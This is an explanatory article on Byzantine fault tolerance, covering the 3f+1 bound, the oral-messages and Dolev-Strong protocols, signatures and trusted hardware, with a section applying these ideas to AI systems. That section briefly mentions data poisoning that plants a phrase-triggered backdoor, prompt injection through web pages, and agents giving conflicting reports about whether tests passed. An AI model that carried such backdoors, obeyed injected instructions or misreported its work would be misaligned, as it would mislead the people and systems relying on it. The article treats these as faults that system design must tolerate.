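# Byzantine agreement and AI systems with faulty or compromised parts

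## The problem of agreeing when some parts lie

Byzantine agreement is a problem in distributed computing. Several components exchange messages and must all settle on one decision, although some of them are faulty and may send anything, including different messages to different recipients. Engineers first met the problem in computers that fly aircraft. It now matters for databases, blockchains and any AI system with many parts, some of which will break or be taken over by an attacker. Researchers call a component honest if it follows its instructions and faulty if it does not. Neither word implies a motive, so a worn-out circuit that outputs wrong numbers "lies" in the same sense as a hijacked one.

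### Three computers and one altimeter

An aircraft can have three computers, A, B and C, all running the same program. Each reads the altitude and commands a climb or a dive, and the aircraft obeys any command that two of them send. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, in *From Byzantine Generals to Hackers*, describes a mechanical way to count the votes, in which three motors move each control surface and any two can overpower the third. If A breaks and commands a dive while B and C command a climb, the plane climbs. Engineers call this triple modular redundancy, and it was the state of the art in the early 1970s.

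The vote works only if the healthy computers all give the same command, which they reliably do only if they start from the same input. If a faulty altimeter sends each computer a different altitude, their commands may conflict even though all three compute correctly. This can also happen when the altimeter works. B may read 10,219 and C 10,220 because the plane moved between the two readings. If the program switches from one command to the other between those figures, two healthy computers send opposite commands, and if A is broken, its command decides the vote. Running one shared wire from the sensor to all three computers does not help. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) points out that a faulty unit can put a marginal signal on the wire, which some computers read as a 0 and others as a 1.

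One solution is for each computer to send its reading to the others, so that all three can apply the same rule, such as taking the median, to the same three numbers. This resolves small differences between honest readings. It also works when one computer reports nonsense, as long as it reports the same nonsense to everyone. If A sends 777 to both B and C, they still have identical lists. But if A sends 777 to B and 10,777 to C, B's median is 10,219 and C's is 10,220. They differ by as much as they did at the start, and in Lamport's account B dives while C climbs. Without signatures, tolerating f faulty components requires at least 3f+1 components in total, so tolerating one faulty computer requires four, and more rounds of relaying can't make three enough.

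Something close to this happened on 13 May 2008, while a space shuttle was being fuelled for mission STS-124. One of its four flight computers began to disagree with the other three. Three seconds later a second one did too, and during troubleshooting the last two also began to disagree, so that no two computers agreed. None of the four was faulty. NASA's *System Agreement Failures* traces the trouble to a cracked diode in a unit that fed them data. The crack shrank some of the bits on the data bus, and only computers with sensitive enough receivers could still detect them. As the crack widened, more receivers lost them. NASA judged that four computers would have been enough to survive such a fault if the designers of the fault-handling software had allowed for it.

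### Where the problem came from

In the 1970s NASA was studying aircraft that would save fuel by flying with greatly reduced stability margins, so their safety would depend on computers working without interruption. It paid SRI International, a research institute in California, to design a computer reliable enough for the job. *SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) describes the result, which was named for Software Implemented Fault Tolerance. According to Lamport, the required rate was less than one catastrophic failure in ten billion hours. Nobody can test a machine for that long, so the team had to prove that the design was reliable, and a proof needs some assumption about how a broken part behaves. Wensley and colleagues decided to rule out a behaviour only where they could show that it was improbable enough, however "unrealistically malicious" it might look. Lying entered the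 theory because a designer who assumes nothing about a fault cannot rule it out.

Their example concerned computers whose clocks have to stay synchronized. Traditionally, each clock was reset to the median of three readings, its own and those of the other two clocks. Suppose clock A runs slightly ahead of clock B, and a faulty clock C sends A a time slightly ahead of A's own and sends B a time slightly behind B's own. A and B then each have the median reading, so neither adjusts. They drift apart until the system fails, even though both follow the rule exactly.

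*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) defines the problem mathematically. Its term "interactive consistency" means that n processors, up to f of them faulty, all compute the same list of n values, one for each processor, in which the entry for every healthy processor is the value it really holds. The paper examines when this is possible. Lamport's later note on the paper credits the SIFT team with posing the problem before he arrived, Robert Shostak with finding the four-processor solution for one fault and proving that fewer processors are not enough, Marshall Pease with extending the solution to any number of faults, and Lamport himself with a version that uses signatures. According to the note, people had generally assumed until then that three processors could tolerate one fault.

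The name comes from the 1982 paper *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. Lamport thought a story would win the problem more attention, so he recast it as one about generals, some of them traitors, who must decide together whether to attack. According to the note on the paper, the generals were originally Albanian, but Lamport made them Byzantine after a colleague, Jack Goldberg, pointed out that Albanians outside Albania might mind.

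Engineers took up the problem unevenly. A former Boeing engineer told Lamport in 1997 that the company's passenger-aircraft designers had taken it into account since coming across the work in 1986, but that its military and space-station teams still did not understand it around 1990. In 2003, *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality*, by Driscoll, Hall and Sivencrona, still had to correct misconceptions among builders of critical systems, and it gave examples of Byzantine failures observed in real systems.

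### Kinds of fault

Faults differ in how much trouble they cause the healthy components. In *Notional 1FT Voting Architecture with Time-Triggered Ethernet*, a NASA presentation on spacecraft computers, Loveless (2016) ranks them in several overlapping grades, four of which matter most here.

| Fault | What the component does | What its peers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Stops and does nothing more | Silence |
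| Omission | Follows its program, but some of its messages go missing | Gaps, possibly in different places |
| Wrong but consistent | Sends a false value to everyone | The same false value |
| Equivocation | Sends conflicting messages to different recipients | Different accounts of the same thing |

A Byzantine fault is arbitrary behaviour, so the term covers all four rows and anything else a component might do. (Some engineers, including Loveless, use the term only for the last row.) Designers who plan for Byzantine faults don't have to list in advance what can go wrong, but their systems need far more resources than systems that tolerate only crashes.

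An experiment that NASA describes is evidence against saving that cost by assuming that simple parts could never equivocate. Researchers bombarded a communication chip for a data network called TTP/C with heavy ions, which flipped bits at random. Some of the flips corrupted the chip's timing, so it sent its messages very slightly too early. Chips with fast clocks accepted those messages and chips with slow clocks rejected them, which split the network into two groups that stopped communicating with each other. The faulty chip had sent the same message to everyone, and the equivocation arose from small differences between the healthy chips that received it.

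### What a protocol has to guarantee

A protocol is the set of rules by which honest components exchange messages and decide. In Byzantine agreement every honest component starts with an input of its own, and the protocol has to meet three conditions:

- **Agreement:** no two honest components output different values.
- **Validity:** if all honest components have the same input, they output that value.
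- **Termination:** every honest component eventually outputs something.

Any two of agreement, validity and termination are easy to satisfy without the third. Without agreement, each component could output its own input; without validity, all could output zero; and without termination, none would have to output anything.

Byzantine broadcast is the version of the problem in which one component, the sender, has an input that the others must learn. Agreement and termination stay the same, but validity now requires that if the sender is honest, every honest component eventually decides on the sender's value (Decentralized Thoughts, *What is Consensus?*, 2019). If the sender is faulty, the honest components may output any value, provided they all output the same one. The altimeter case is a broadcast problem, with the altimeter as the sender.

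When message delays have a known limit and most components are honest, a solution to either agreement or broadcast can be used to solve the other. Components can reach agreement by each broadcasting their input, so that all honest components hold the same list, and then each taking the most common entry. A sender can broadcast a value by sending it to every component, after which the components run an agreement protocol on what they received. Older papers do not always separate the two problems. Dolev and colleagues (1982), for example, use "Byzantine Agreement" to mean guaranteeing that one value is delivered to many recipients, which is now called broadcast.

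### Time, order and replicas

What a protocol can achieve depends heavily on its assumptions about message delay. In a synchronous system, every message arrives within a known time limit, so a missing message is evidence of a fault. Lamport and colleagues show that if sending and delivering a message takes at most μ, and healthy clocks differ by at most τ, then a message due to start at time T must arrive by T + μ + τ on the receiver's clock. If it does not, something has failed. An asynchronous system has no such limit, so a receiver cannot tell whether a silent component is dead or merely slow, however long it waits. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1984) studies systems between these two. In a partially synchronous system, as the term is used here, a limit on delay holds, but only from some moment that the components do not know. This is a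 reasonable model of an ordinary network, which usually delivers messages promptly but is sometimes congested.

Agreement protocols offer two kinds of guarantee. Safety means that honest components never decide differently, and liveness means that they eventually decide. A protocol for uncertain networks can preserve safety through any delay but lose liveness until messages flow again. Whether that is acceptable depends on the application. A bank can hold a transfer for a minute, but the unstable aircraft that Lamport describes would lose its wings if the computer stopped for 20 milliseconds.

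Most services need a long series of decisions, and the standard way to make them is state machine replication. Several replicas start in the same state, run the same deterministic program (one that always does the same thing with the same input) and process the same inputs in the same order, so they stay identical. The order matters because an account holding 100 ends at 165 if a deposit of 50 comes before 10 percent interest, but at 160 if the interest comes first. The replicas therefore run an agreement protocol to decide which input comes first, which second, and so on. A user who sends a request waits for f+1 identical replies. Since at most f replicas are faulty, at least one of those replies comes from an honest replica.

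### The parts of a large AI system

"Component" can mean several things in an AI system, and the choice changes which faults are likely.

The lowest-level parts are accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic. A chip can crash, or it can return a wrong sum without raising an error. During training, many chips pool their results at every step, so one wrong result can end up in every copy of the model.

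At the next level up, copies of a single model serve users in parallel. They resemble ideal replicas, with two reservations. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so identical copies given the same input may produce different outputs. An attacker who slips poisoned examples into the training data can also plant the same behaviour in every copy, triggered only by a certain phrase.

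Other systems divide the work among specialised modules: one model plans, another retrieves documents, and a third screens requests. A common fault in these systems is drift, in which a reliable module gradually becomes unreliable because its inputs change over months or because developers update one module but not the ones it works with. Because the failure is gradual, it is hard to say on a given day whether the module counts towards f.

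Agents with tools are language models that browse, run code and send messages to one another. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page may follow them and begin sending messages that serve the attacker. Agents can also equivocate without an attacker, because a language model writes each message anew from the text it is given. The same agent may report to a planner that the tests passed and to a reviewer that they failed.

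### Agreeing and being right

None of the definitions above requires the agreed value to be true. Lamport and colleagues wanted the loyal generals to adopt the same plan, and they wanted to prevent a few traitors from making them adopt a bad one. They did not formalize the second requirement because that would have meant defining a bad plan precisely. They argued for majority voting on the grounds that a few traitors can swing the result only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither plan can be called bad. This argument is reasonable for a judgement call about whether to attack, but much weaker for a question of fact. If ten honest models split five to five on whether a piece of code has a security hole, one of the two answers is wrong, and a single corrupted model's vote can determine which one is adopted.

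A worked example from Loveless shows how the two questions differ in a real design. Three spacecraft computers each read their own instrument and get 56, 59 and 60, while a fourth unit only relays messages. The second computer, which read 59, is faulty and reports a different number to each of its three peers. After two rounds of exchange, the healthy computers find no majority among the reports of that reading, so they leave it blank and take 58, the midpoint of 56 and 60. They agree exactly, but they have lost the second instrument's reading, even though that instrument may have been working perfectly. If the other two instruments both read high, then 58 is too high, and the computers can't discover this by exchanging more messages. Like the 1982 paper, Loveless recommends adding more input devices.

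Computers can also disagree when their readings are accurate. The computers that read 10,219 and 10,220 were both right, to within the movement of the plane, but they sent opposite commands.

The first kind of gap is more worrying for AI systems. Three copies of a model that learned the same falsehood in training will satisfy agreement, validity and termination while giving every user the wrong answer. Some protocols narrow the gap with a condition called external validity, under which honest components may decide only on a value that passes a fixed test. This helps when a program can run the test, as with a mathematical proof or code with a good test suite. Usually no program can test a medical recommendation or a plan of action, so the replicas' decisions on these can be no better than the evidence and training they share.

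## Why tolerating f liars takes 3f+1 components

Median voting fails when one of three flight computers sends different numbers to the other two, and without signatures no other rule works either. The same is true of any larger system in which a third or more of the components may be faulty. The proof applies to synchronous systems, so the limit holds even with the most favourable timing.

The broadcast version of the problem is the easiest to follow. The sender is a commander, and the value is "attack" or "retreat". Agreement means that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order, and validity means that if the commander is loyal, they obey the commander's order.

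### Two situations that look the same

Lamport and colleagues start with one commander and two lieutenants. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Validity requires Lieutenant 1 to attack.

Suppose instead that the commander is the traitor, and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 is loyal and reports the order to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages as when Lieutenant 2 was lying, so Lieutenant 1 must again attack. Lieutenant 2 has an order to retreat and a report of an order to attack, and by the same reasoning must retreat. The two loyal lieutenants therefore do opposite things. Each can work out that one of the other two generals is lying, but not which one.

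Lamport and colleagues then tell their readers to be "very suspicious" of this argument. They had seen equally plausible proofs of false results, and they knew of no area of computer science or mathematics where informal reasoning was more likely to go wrong than this one. The argument covers only one order and one report, but the lieutenants in a real protocol could question each other for a thousand rounds. An impossibility proof has to rule out every such protocol.

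Later work confirmed the warning. *Formal Verification of an Oral Messages Algorithm for Interactive Consistency* (Rushby, 1992) reports that researchers at SRI found errors when they checked algorithms of this kind by computer. The published analysis of one clock-synchronization algorithm was wrong in several details. An agreement algorithm by Thambidurai and Park was itself wrong, as was its proof.

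### The hexagon proof

Pease and colleagues had already given a rigorous proof in 1980. *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems* (Fischer, Lynch and Merritt, 1986) gives a shorter one. *Foundations of Blockchains Lecture #3* (Roughgarden, 2021) presents that shorter proof as a thought experiment with six computers.

Suppose somebody has a program that solves broadcast for three components, A, B and C, any one of which may be faulty. A is the commander. To start, each copy of the program needs the addresses of its two peers and has to know which of the three is the commander. A also needs an order to send. Now take two computers for each role, call the second set A′, B′ and C′, and connect all six in a ring:

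A – B – C′ – A′ – B′ – C – back to A

A receives the order "retreat", A′ receives the order "attack", and all six computers start. Each has one neighbour in each of the other two roles, which is all the program requires, so it runs normally. The program's guarantees apply only to a system of three components, but they still determine what some of the computers in the ring must do.

Suppose A and B are honest members of an ordinary group of three, A is the commander with the order "retreat", and C is faulty. C can run four copies of the program, in the roles of C, B′, A′ and C′, linked as they are in the ring. It relays messages between A and its copy of C, and between B and its copy of C′. A and B then receive exactly the messages they would receive in the ring, so they behave the same way. Because A is honest, validity requires B to output "retreat", so B must also output "retreat" in the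 ring.

The same trick works for two other pairs of neighbours:

| Honest pair | Roles the faulty component simulates | What the program's guarantees require |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | C, B′, A′, C′ | Validity: B outputs "retreat" |
| A′ and C′ | B′, C, A, B | Validity: C′ outputs "attack" |
| B and C′ | A, C, B′, A′ | Agreement: B and C′ output the same order |

No run of the ring can satisfy all three rows, so the program cannot exist. The argument holds regardless of how the program works or how many rounds it takes, which closes the gap in the story of the two lieutenants. The faulty component only has to run the protocol several times over and does not need to find a weakness in it.

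### From three components to any number

Six components cannot tolerate two liars either. If a protocol let them do so, three generals could run it by each simulating two of the components and obeying the order those two settled on. A single traitor would corrupt at most two of the six components, which the protocol tolerates, so the loyal generals would agree. That would solve the problem for three generals and one traitor, which the hexagon argument rules out.

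Lamport and colleagues use this argument for every n from 3 to 3f. Each of the three generals simulates about a third of the components, but at most f. One general simulates the commander and up to f−1 lieutenants.

Each additional liar therefore takes three more components to tolerate. Four, five or six components can tolerate one liar, but it takes seven to tolerate two and ten to tolerate three. Adding a fifth and sixth computer to a set of four provides spares, but no extra protection against simultaneous lies.

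### Approximate agreement and coin flips

The difficulty may come from requiring exact agreement. Lamport and colleagues tested this with a version of the problem in which the commander orders a time of attack. Loyal lieutenants need only attack within ten minutes of one another and, if the commander is loyal, within ten minutes of the ordered time.

If three generals, one of them a traitor, could agree approximately on a time, they could also agree exactly on whether to attack. The commander sends 1:00 for attack and 2:00 for retreat. After running the approximate protocol, a lieutenant with a time of 1:10 or earlier decides to attack, and one with a time of 1:50 or later decides to retreat. A lieutenant with a time in between asks the other lieutenant and copies that decision, or retreats if the other is also undecided.

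If the commander is loyal, a loyal lieutenant's time is within ten minutes of the right hour, so the lieutenant decides correctly without asking the other. If the commander is the traitor, both lieutenants are loyal and their times are at most ten minutes apart. They can't decide in opposite ways, because that would require one to have 1:10 or earlier and the other 1:50 or later, and an undecided lieutenant gets an honest answer from the other. The approximate protocol would therefore produce exact agreement among three generals with one traitor. Since that is impossible, the approximate protocol is impossible too. The simulation argument extends this result to every n up to 3f. Algorithms that discard extreme values and average the rest face the same limit.

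The limit also applies to randomized protocols. Suppose a protocol may flip coins and may break each of its guarantees with probability up to ε. In the ring, B outputs "retreat" with probability at least 1−ε, and C′ outputs "attack" with probability at least 1−ε, so they disagree with probability at least 1−2ε. The agreement guarantee allows this with probability at most ε, so ε must be at least one third. Decentralized Thoughts' *Crusader Agreement with ≤ 1/3 Error is Impossible for n ≤ 3f* (2021) shows that this holds even for crusader agreement, a weaker goal in which honest components may also output "undecided" and agreement fails only if one of them outputs 0 and another outputs 1.

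Graham and Yao (1989), in *On the Improbability of Reaching Byzantine Agreements*, calculated the highest probability with which three generals can reach agreement when one is a traitor. If the traitor has to choose each round's messages before seeing what the loyal generals send in that round, the best protocol succeeds with probability 2/3, a result they credit to Karlin and Yao. If the traitor can see those messages first, the probability falls to (√5−1)/2, or about 0.618.

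In the protocol that achieves 0.618, the commander sends an order to both lieutenants. Lieutenant 1 adopts it with probability 0.618, otherwise adopts the opposite, and tells Lieutenant 2 the result. If that matches the order Lieutenant 2 received, Lieutenant 2 adopts it. If not, Lieutenant 2 keeps to the commander's order with probability 0.618 and otherwise switches. A commander who sends conflicting orders divides the lieutenants only if both stick to what they received, which happens with probability 0.618², or about 0.382. But even when nobody is faulty, Lieutenant 1 disobeys the commander 38 percent of the time, which makes the protocol unsuitable for an aircraft.

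### An algorithm for 3f+1 components

The problem becomes solvable with one more component. Lamport and colleagues call their algorithm OM(f), for "oral messages", which are unsigned messages whose contents the sender fully controls. It assumes that every message arrives as sent, and that the receiver knows who sent it and can detect a missing message.

OM(0) is for systems with no traitors. The commander sends a value to every lieutenant, and each lieutenant uses what it receives, or "retreat" if nothing arrives. For f greater than 0, OM(f) has three steps:

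1. The commander sends its value to every lieutenant.
2. Each lieutenant takes the value it received, or "retreat" if nothing arrived, and passes it to the other n−2 lieutenants by acting as the commander in OM(f−1).
3. Each lieutenant now holds n−1 values, one directly from the commander and one by way of each other lieutenant. It outputs the majority value, or "retreat" if there is no majority.

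If the values are numbers, the median can replace the majority in step 3.

Suppose there are four generals, a commander and three lieutenants, and only Lieutenant 3 is a traitor. The commander orders an attack. Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander and Lieutenant 2 and, say, "retreat" from Lieutenant 3, so Lieutenant 1 follows the majority and attacks. Lieutenant 2 also receives two truthful reports and one lie, and attacks as well. With only three generals, one of them a traitor, Lieutenant 1 would have had one report of "attack" and one of "retreat", with no majority to follow.

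Now suppose the commander is the traitor and sends "attack" to Lieutenants 1 and 3 but "retreat" to Lieutenant 2. All three lieutenants are loyal, so they relay what they heard. Each ends up with the same list of two attacks and one retreat, so all three attack. If the commander had sent three different values, there would have been no majority, but the lists would still have been identical, and all three would have retreated. In both cases, the lieutenants agree without finding out who the traitor is.

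A single round of relaying is not enough against two traitors, because a lieutenant may help a lying commander. Suppose there are seven generals, and the traitors are the commander and Lieutenant 6. The commander sends "attack" to Lieutenants 1, 2 and 3 and "retreat" to Lieutenants 4 and 5. After one round of relaying, each loyal lieutenant has three attacks, two retreats and whatever Lieutenant 6 told it. If Lieutenant 6 tells Lieutenant 1 "attack" and Lieutenant 2 "retreat", Lieutenant 1 counts four to two and attacks, while Lieutenant 2 counts three to three and retreats by default. OM(2) prevents this by having the lieutenants also compare what Lieutenant 6 told each of them, so that they all use the same value for it.

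The lieutenants relay reports about reports, and each message has to list the generals it came through. The commander sends n−1 messages, each lieutenant relays the order to n−2 others, each of those messages goes on to n−3 more, and so on for f+1 rounds.

| n | f | Messages in each round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 + 6 | 9 |
| 7 | 2 | 6 + 30 + 120 | 156 |
| 10 | 3 | 9 + 72 + 504 + 3,024 | 3,609 |

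For 13 generals and four traitors, the total is 108,384 reports. Generals can bundle many reports into one message, but they still have to send them all. OM(f) is therefore mainly useful as proof that 3f+1 components are enough. Dolev, Fischer and colleagues soon found a method whose traffic grows only polynomially, though it takes 2f+3 rounds instead of f+1 (*An Efficient Algorithm for Byzantine Agreement without Authentication*, 1982).

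### Why the algorithm is correct

The proof is by induction. It shows that the simplest version of the algorithm works, then that each version works if the next simpler one does. It covers loyal and disloyal commanders separately.

Suppose the commander is loyal, k of the generals are traitors, and the generals run OM(r), where r is the depth of the algorithm. Then every loyal lieutenant ends up with the commander's value v whenever n > 2k + r. For r = 0, this holds because messages arrive as sent. For larger r, each loyal lieutenant receives v and relays it by running OM(r−1) among the n−1 lieutenants. Because n−1 > 2k + (r−1), the result for r−1 applies, and every loyal lieutenant gets v from every other loyal lieutenant. Also, n−1 > 2k, so more than half the lieutenants are loyal and the majority value is v. The proof keeps k separate from r because removing a loyal commander from the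 group reduces the depth but not the number of traitors. Setting both k and r to f gives the condition n > 3f.

If the commander is a traitor, at most f−1 of the lieutenants are. There are more than 3f−1 lieutenants, which is more than 3(f−1), so by induction OM(f−1) works among them. Any two loyal lieutenants therefore obtain the same value for each lieutenant, including the disloyal ones, so they compute the same majority.

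Rushby checked this proof by computer and found no flaw, which is reassuring given the warning about informal reasoning. The work took him about four days. Bevier and Young had needed about a month to verify the algorithm and concluded that the published proof skipped some complications, but Rushby attributes these complications to how they set up the problem.

### Networks with missing links

OM(f) assumes that every general can send messages directly to every other. In most large networks they can't, so agreement also depends on how the components are connected. Dolev (1982), in *The Byzantine generals strike again*, proved that agreement despite f liars is possible if and only if the network has at least 3f+1 components and a connectivity of at least 2f+1. Connectivity is the smallest number of components whose removal would split the network into parts that can't reach each other. In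 a fully linked network of n components, it is defined as n−1.

Having 3f+1 computers is not enough if too few routes connect them. In a ring of 100 computers, removing two can split the ring, so its connectivity is 2 and it cannot tolerate even one liar. Every message between the two parts passes through one of those two computers. If they deliver different versions of a message, the receivers cannot tell which computer altered it. With three separate routes, the sender can send a copy along each, and one liar can corrupt only one copy. In general, 2f+1 separate routes let the receiver take a majority that f liars cannot overturn.

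Lamport and colleagues' version of OM for incomplete networks still needed a direct link between every pair of generals when there were only 3f+1, the minimum. Under Dolev's condition, seven components need only 18 of the 21 possible links to tolerate two liars. A broken link also counts toward the number of faults the system can tolerate, because from one end it looks the same as a failure of the component at the other.

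The number of components needed can drop to 2f+1 if every three components share a channel on which both listeners are certain to receive the same message. Such a channel makes equivocation much harder. An ordinary shared wire does not qualify, because the listeners can still read a marginal signal differently.

### What the bound assumes

The hexagon proof works only if the faulty component can imitate its honest peers. In the row of the table where B and C′ are honest, a faulty A has to simulate B′ and C and make up all the messages they would send. Roughgarden points out that A cannot do this if the protocol makes every component sign its messages with a secret key, because A does not have the keys of B and C. Signatures remove the 3f+1 bound in synchronous systems, but the bound still applies when message delays are unpredictable. Decentralized Thoughts' *Byzantine Agreement is Impossible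 for n ≤ 3f* (2019) states more generally that the proof needs an attacker able to simulate n+f components, which is four when n is 3 and f is 1. An attacker may also lack the computing power to do this, and some blockchains rely on that by making participation require a lot of computation.

Designers also have to choose f in advance. A system of four components built to tolerate one liar has no guarantee against two, and Dolev and colleagues observe that agreement can then fail without alerting any correct component. The problem is not specific to their algorithm, because honest components cannot, in general, tell whether a sender gave out conflicting values or faulty components made up the evidence against it. The guarantee therefore depends on the estimate of f, which running the protocol does not test.

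The bound concerns worst-case faults. It rules out a guarantee for three components, but three computers will still survive many of the faults that occur in practice, such as a crash or a wrong value sent identically to everyone. A worn-out circuit is very unlikely to run four coordinated copies of a protocol, but it may send the two conflicting messages that defeat a simple vote. A designer who uses only three computers therefore needs evidence that such faults are rare enough. Evidence about random faults is of little use against an attacker who has taken over one computer, since that computer already has the program needed to imitate the others.

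## What signatures and trusted hardware change

Three generals cannot cope with one traitor because a traitor can misreport what another general said. Digital signatures remove that ability. A component computes a signature from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. Lamport and colleagues assume that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed message without detection. They assume nothing about the traitors' signatures, so traitors may share their keys and sign for one another.

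### Three generals who sign their orders

Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 2 claims the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 2 now has to produce a retreat order signed by the commander, and no such order exists. Lieutenant 1 ignores the claim and attacks.

Suppose instead that the commander is the traitor, and signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other. The lieutenants exchange their signed orders, so each holds both. Nobody else could have signed the two orders, so they know the commander is a traitor. They then both follow a rule fixed in advance for this case, such as retreating. Three generals can therefore tolerate one traitor.

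Katz (2021), in *Broadcast and Byzantine Agreement*, stresses that this works only if all components hold the same list of public keys. If a faulty component could give its peers different public keys for itself, one peer might accept a signature that another rejected, and the peers could again disagree about what the faulty component had sent. Somebody therefore has to distribute the keys reliably before the protocol starts.

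How strong a signature has to be depends on the expected faults. Lamport and colleagues suggest guarding against random malfunctions by multiplying the message by a secret odd number and keeping the remainder after division by P, a large power of two. A broken circuit that does not hold the secret number would produce the right result about once in P attempts. Anyone able to check such a signature can also work out the secret number, so preventing deliberate forgery requires proper cryptography. Signed messages also need sequence numbers, or a faulty component could resend an old order as if it were new.

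### The Dolev–Strong protocol

The lieutenants' exchange works only if they refuse orders that arrive late. Decentralized Thoughts (2019) gives an example of how it fails otherwise. Suppose the sender sends a signed value in round 1 and everyone forwards it in round 2. Each component then outputs the value if it has received exactly one, and a default otherwise. A faulty sender can stay silent in round 1 and send a signed value to just one component in round 2. That component has no round left to forward the value, so it outputs the value while the others output the default.

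Dolev and Strong (1982), in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, solved this by tying the number of signatures to the round. A component accepts a value in round r only if r different components have signed it, starting with the sender. The protocol then has three steps:

1. In round 1, the sender signs its value and sends it to everyone.
2. In each later round, a component that has just accepted a new value adds its own signature and sends the value to everyone, with all the signatures. It does this for the first two values it accepts and ignores any others.
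3. After round f+1, a component that has accepted exactly one value outputs it. A component that has accepted none, or two, outputs the default.

An honest sender signs only one value. Every honest component accepts it in round 1 and can never accept another, which gives validity.

To show agreement, suppose an honest component accepts a value in round r. If r is at most f, the component adds its signature and relays the value, which reaches everyone in round r+1 with the r+1 signatures it needs. If r is f+1, no round is left for relaying, but the value already carries f+1 signatures. At most f of them can come from faulty components, so at least one honest component signed the value in an earlier round and sent it to everyone. In both cases, the other honest components also accept the value, unless they already hold two values and will output the default anyway. If the sender signed more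 than two values, every honest component ends up with two of them and outputs the default.

So f+1 rounds are enough, and no protocol can guarantee agreement in fewer. Lamport and colleagues had published a very similar protocol. As Decentralized Thoughts points out, their description of the algorithm has no explicit rule that lieutenants must reject late messages, though a later section of their paper gives a deadline for each number of signatures. Their version could also require as many messages as the unsigned algorithm OM(f). Dolev and Strong's limit of two relayed values reduces the total to the order of n². With 13 generals and four traitors, honest generals send at most 300 messages, each with up to five signatures, whereas OM(4) requires 108,384 reports.

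### Two liars among four components

Tolerating two faulty components takes seven components without signatures, but four are enough for broadcast with signatures. Suppose the four are A, B, C and D, where A is the sender, A and B are faulty, and C and D are honest. With two faulty components (f = 2), the protocol runs for three rounds. A has signed both "attack" and "retreat", and A and B act to make C and D output different values.

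| What the liars try | How C and D respond | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In round 1, A sends "attack" to C and "retreat" to D | Each adds its signature and relays its order in round 2 | Both hold two orders and output the default |
| A sends "attack" to both. In round 2, B sends D "retreat", signed by A and B | D accepts it, adds a third signature and relays it in round 3 | Both hold two orders and output the default |
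| A sends "attack" to both. In round 3, B sends D "retreat", signed by A and B | D rejects it, because round 3 requires three signatures | Both hold only "attack" and output it |

If the protocol stopped after two rounds, the liars could succeed by sending "retreat" to D in round 2, because D would hold two orders and C only one. Sending it in round 3 fails because the order would need three signatures and the liars have only two between them. They could get a third only from C or D, and whichever signed would also relay the order to the other.

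Whenever C and D hold both signed orders, they can prove to anyone that A is at fault, which they could not do with unsigned messages. Signatures do not provide such proof against a component that only stays silent.

### Broadcast and agreement have different limits

The Dolev–Strong protocol uses signatures to achieve broadcast for any number of faulty parts f below n. But agreement on everyone's inputs requires n to be at least 2f+1, even with perfect signatures and prompt messages.

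Katz leaves the reason as an exercise, but an example with four components shows it. Suppose up to two may be faulty (f = 2), A and B have input 0, C and D have input 1, and all four follow the protocol exactly. If C and D are faulty and only behaving like honest components with input 1, every honest component has input 0, so validity requires A and B to output 0. By the same reasoning, if A and B are the faulty ones, C and D must output 1. If none are faulty, agreement requires all four to output the same value. The messages are identical in all three cases, so no protocol can meet all these requirements. Signatures do not help, because no component has forged a message or equivocated.

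If at most f components are faulty, 2f+1 components are enough to guarantee that when all the honest ones have the same input, they agree on it. Each component broadcasts its input with the Dolev–Strong protocol, and the honest components choose the most common input. At least f+1 of the inputs come from honest components, so the faulty ones cannot outvote an input that all the honest ones share.

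Users who take no part in the protocol also need an honest majority of servers. A server accepts a value with three signatures if it arrives in round 3 and must reject it if it arrives later. But as Decentralized Thoughts explains, the server cannot later prove to a user when the value arrived. The user has to rely on what most servers report, which doesn't work if half of them are faulty. Users of an AI service usually see only its replies, so the requirement of 2f+1 servers to tolerate f faults is more relevant to them than the number of faults the broadcast itself could survive.

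### Why signatures are not enough when messages may be late

The Dolev–Strong protocol rejects late messages, so it needs a known limit on message delay. According to Decentralized Thoughts, the 3f+1 bound holds in a partially synchronous network even if the components can sign messages and a trusted party has distributed the keys.

Suppose that of three replicas, P and Q are honest and L is faulty. L might never answer, so P and Q cannot each require more than two votes, including their own. While the network delays messages between P and Q, L sends P a signed statement that request number 7 is a deposit, and sends Q a signed statement that it is a withdrawal. P and Q each have two votes for the version they received, so they carry it out. When they later compare messages, L's signatures prove that L is faulty, but their records have already diverged.

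A system can avoid this if L is physically unable to sign two versions of request number 7. Designers therefore give each replica a small trusted part that keeps working correctly even when an attacker controls the rest of the machine. *Communication-Efficient BFT Protocols Using Small Trusted Hardware to Tolerate Minority Corruption*, by Yandamuri, Abraham and colleagues, reports that using hardware to prevent equivocation raises the share of faulty components such networks can tolerate from just under a third to just under a half, but usually requires more communication.

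| Problem | Smallest n without signatures | With signatures | With signatures and trusted parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast, known limit on delay | 3f+1 | f+1 | f+1 |
| Agreement on everyone's inputs, known limit on delay | 3f+1 | 2f+1 | 2f+1 |
| Agreement, no known limit on delay | 3f+1 | 3f+1 | 2f+1 |

### Trusted logs and counters

*Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007) proposed a trusted log. A replica can add entries to the end of the log but cannot replace them, and the trusted part signs statements of what each position holds. A faulty replica can still log a false entry, but it must show everyone the same one. In the paper's test, a network file system running on replicas with such logs was about 4 percent slower than on PBFT, a standard protocol that needs 3f+1 replicas.

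Veronese, Correia and colleagues, in *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, reduced the trusted part to a counter. In their protocol, MinBFT, one replica, the primary, puts requests in order. It passes each request to its counter, which increases by one and returns a certificate binding the new number to that request. The other replicas check the certificate and send out certified messages of their own. A replica carries out the request once it has f+1 matching messages.

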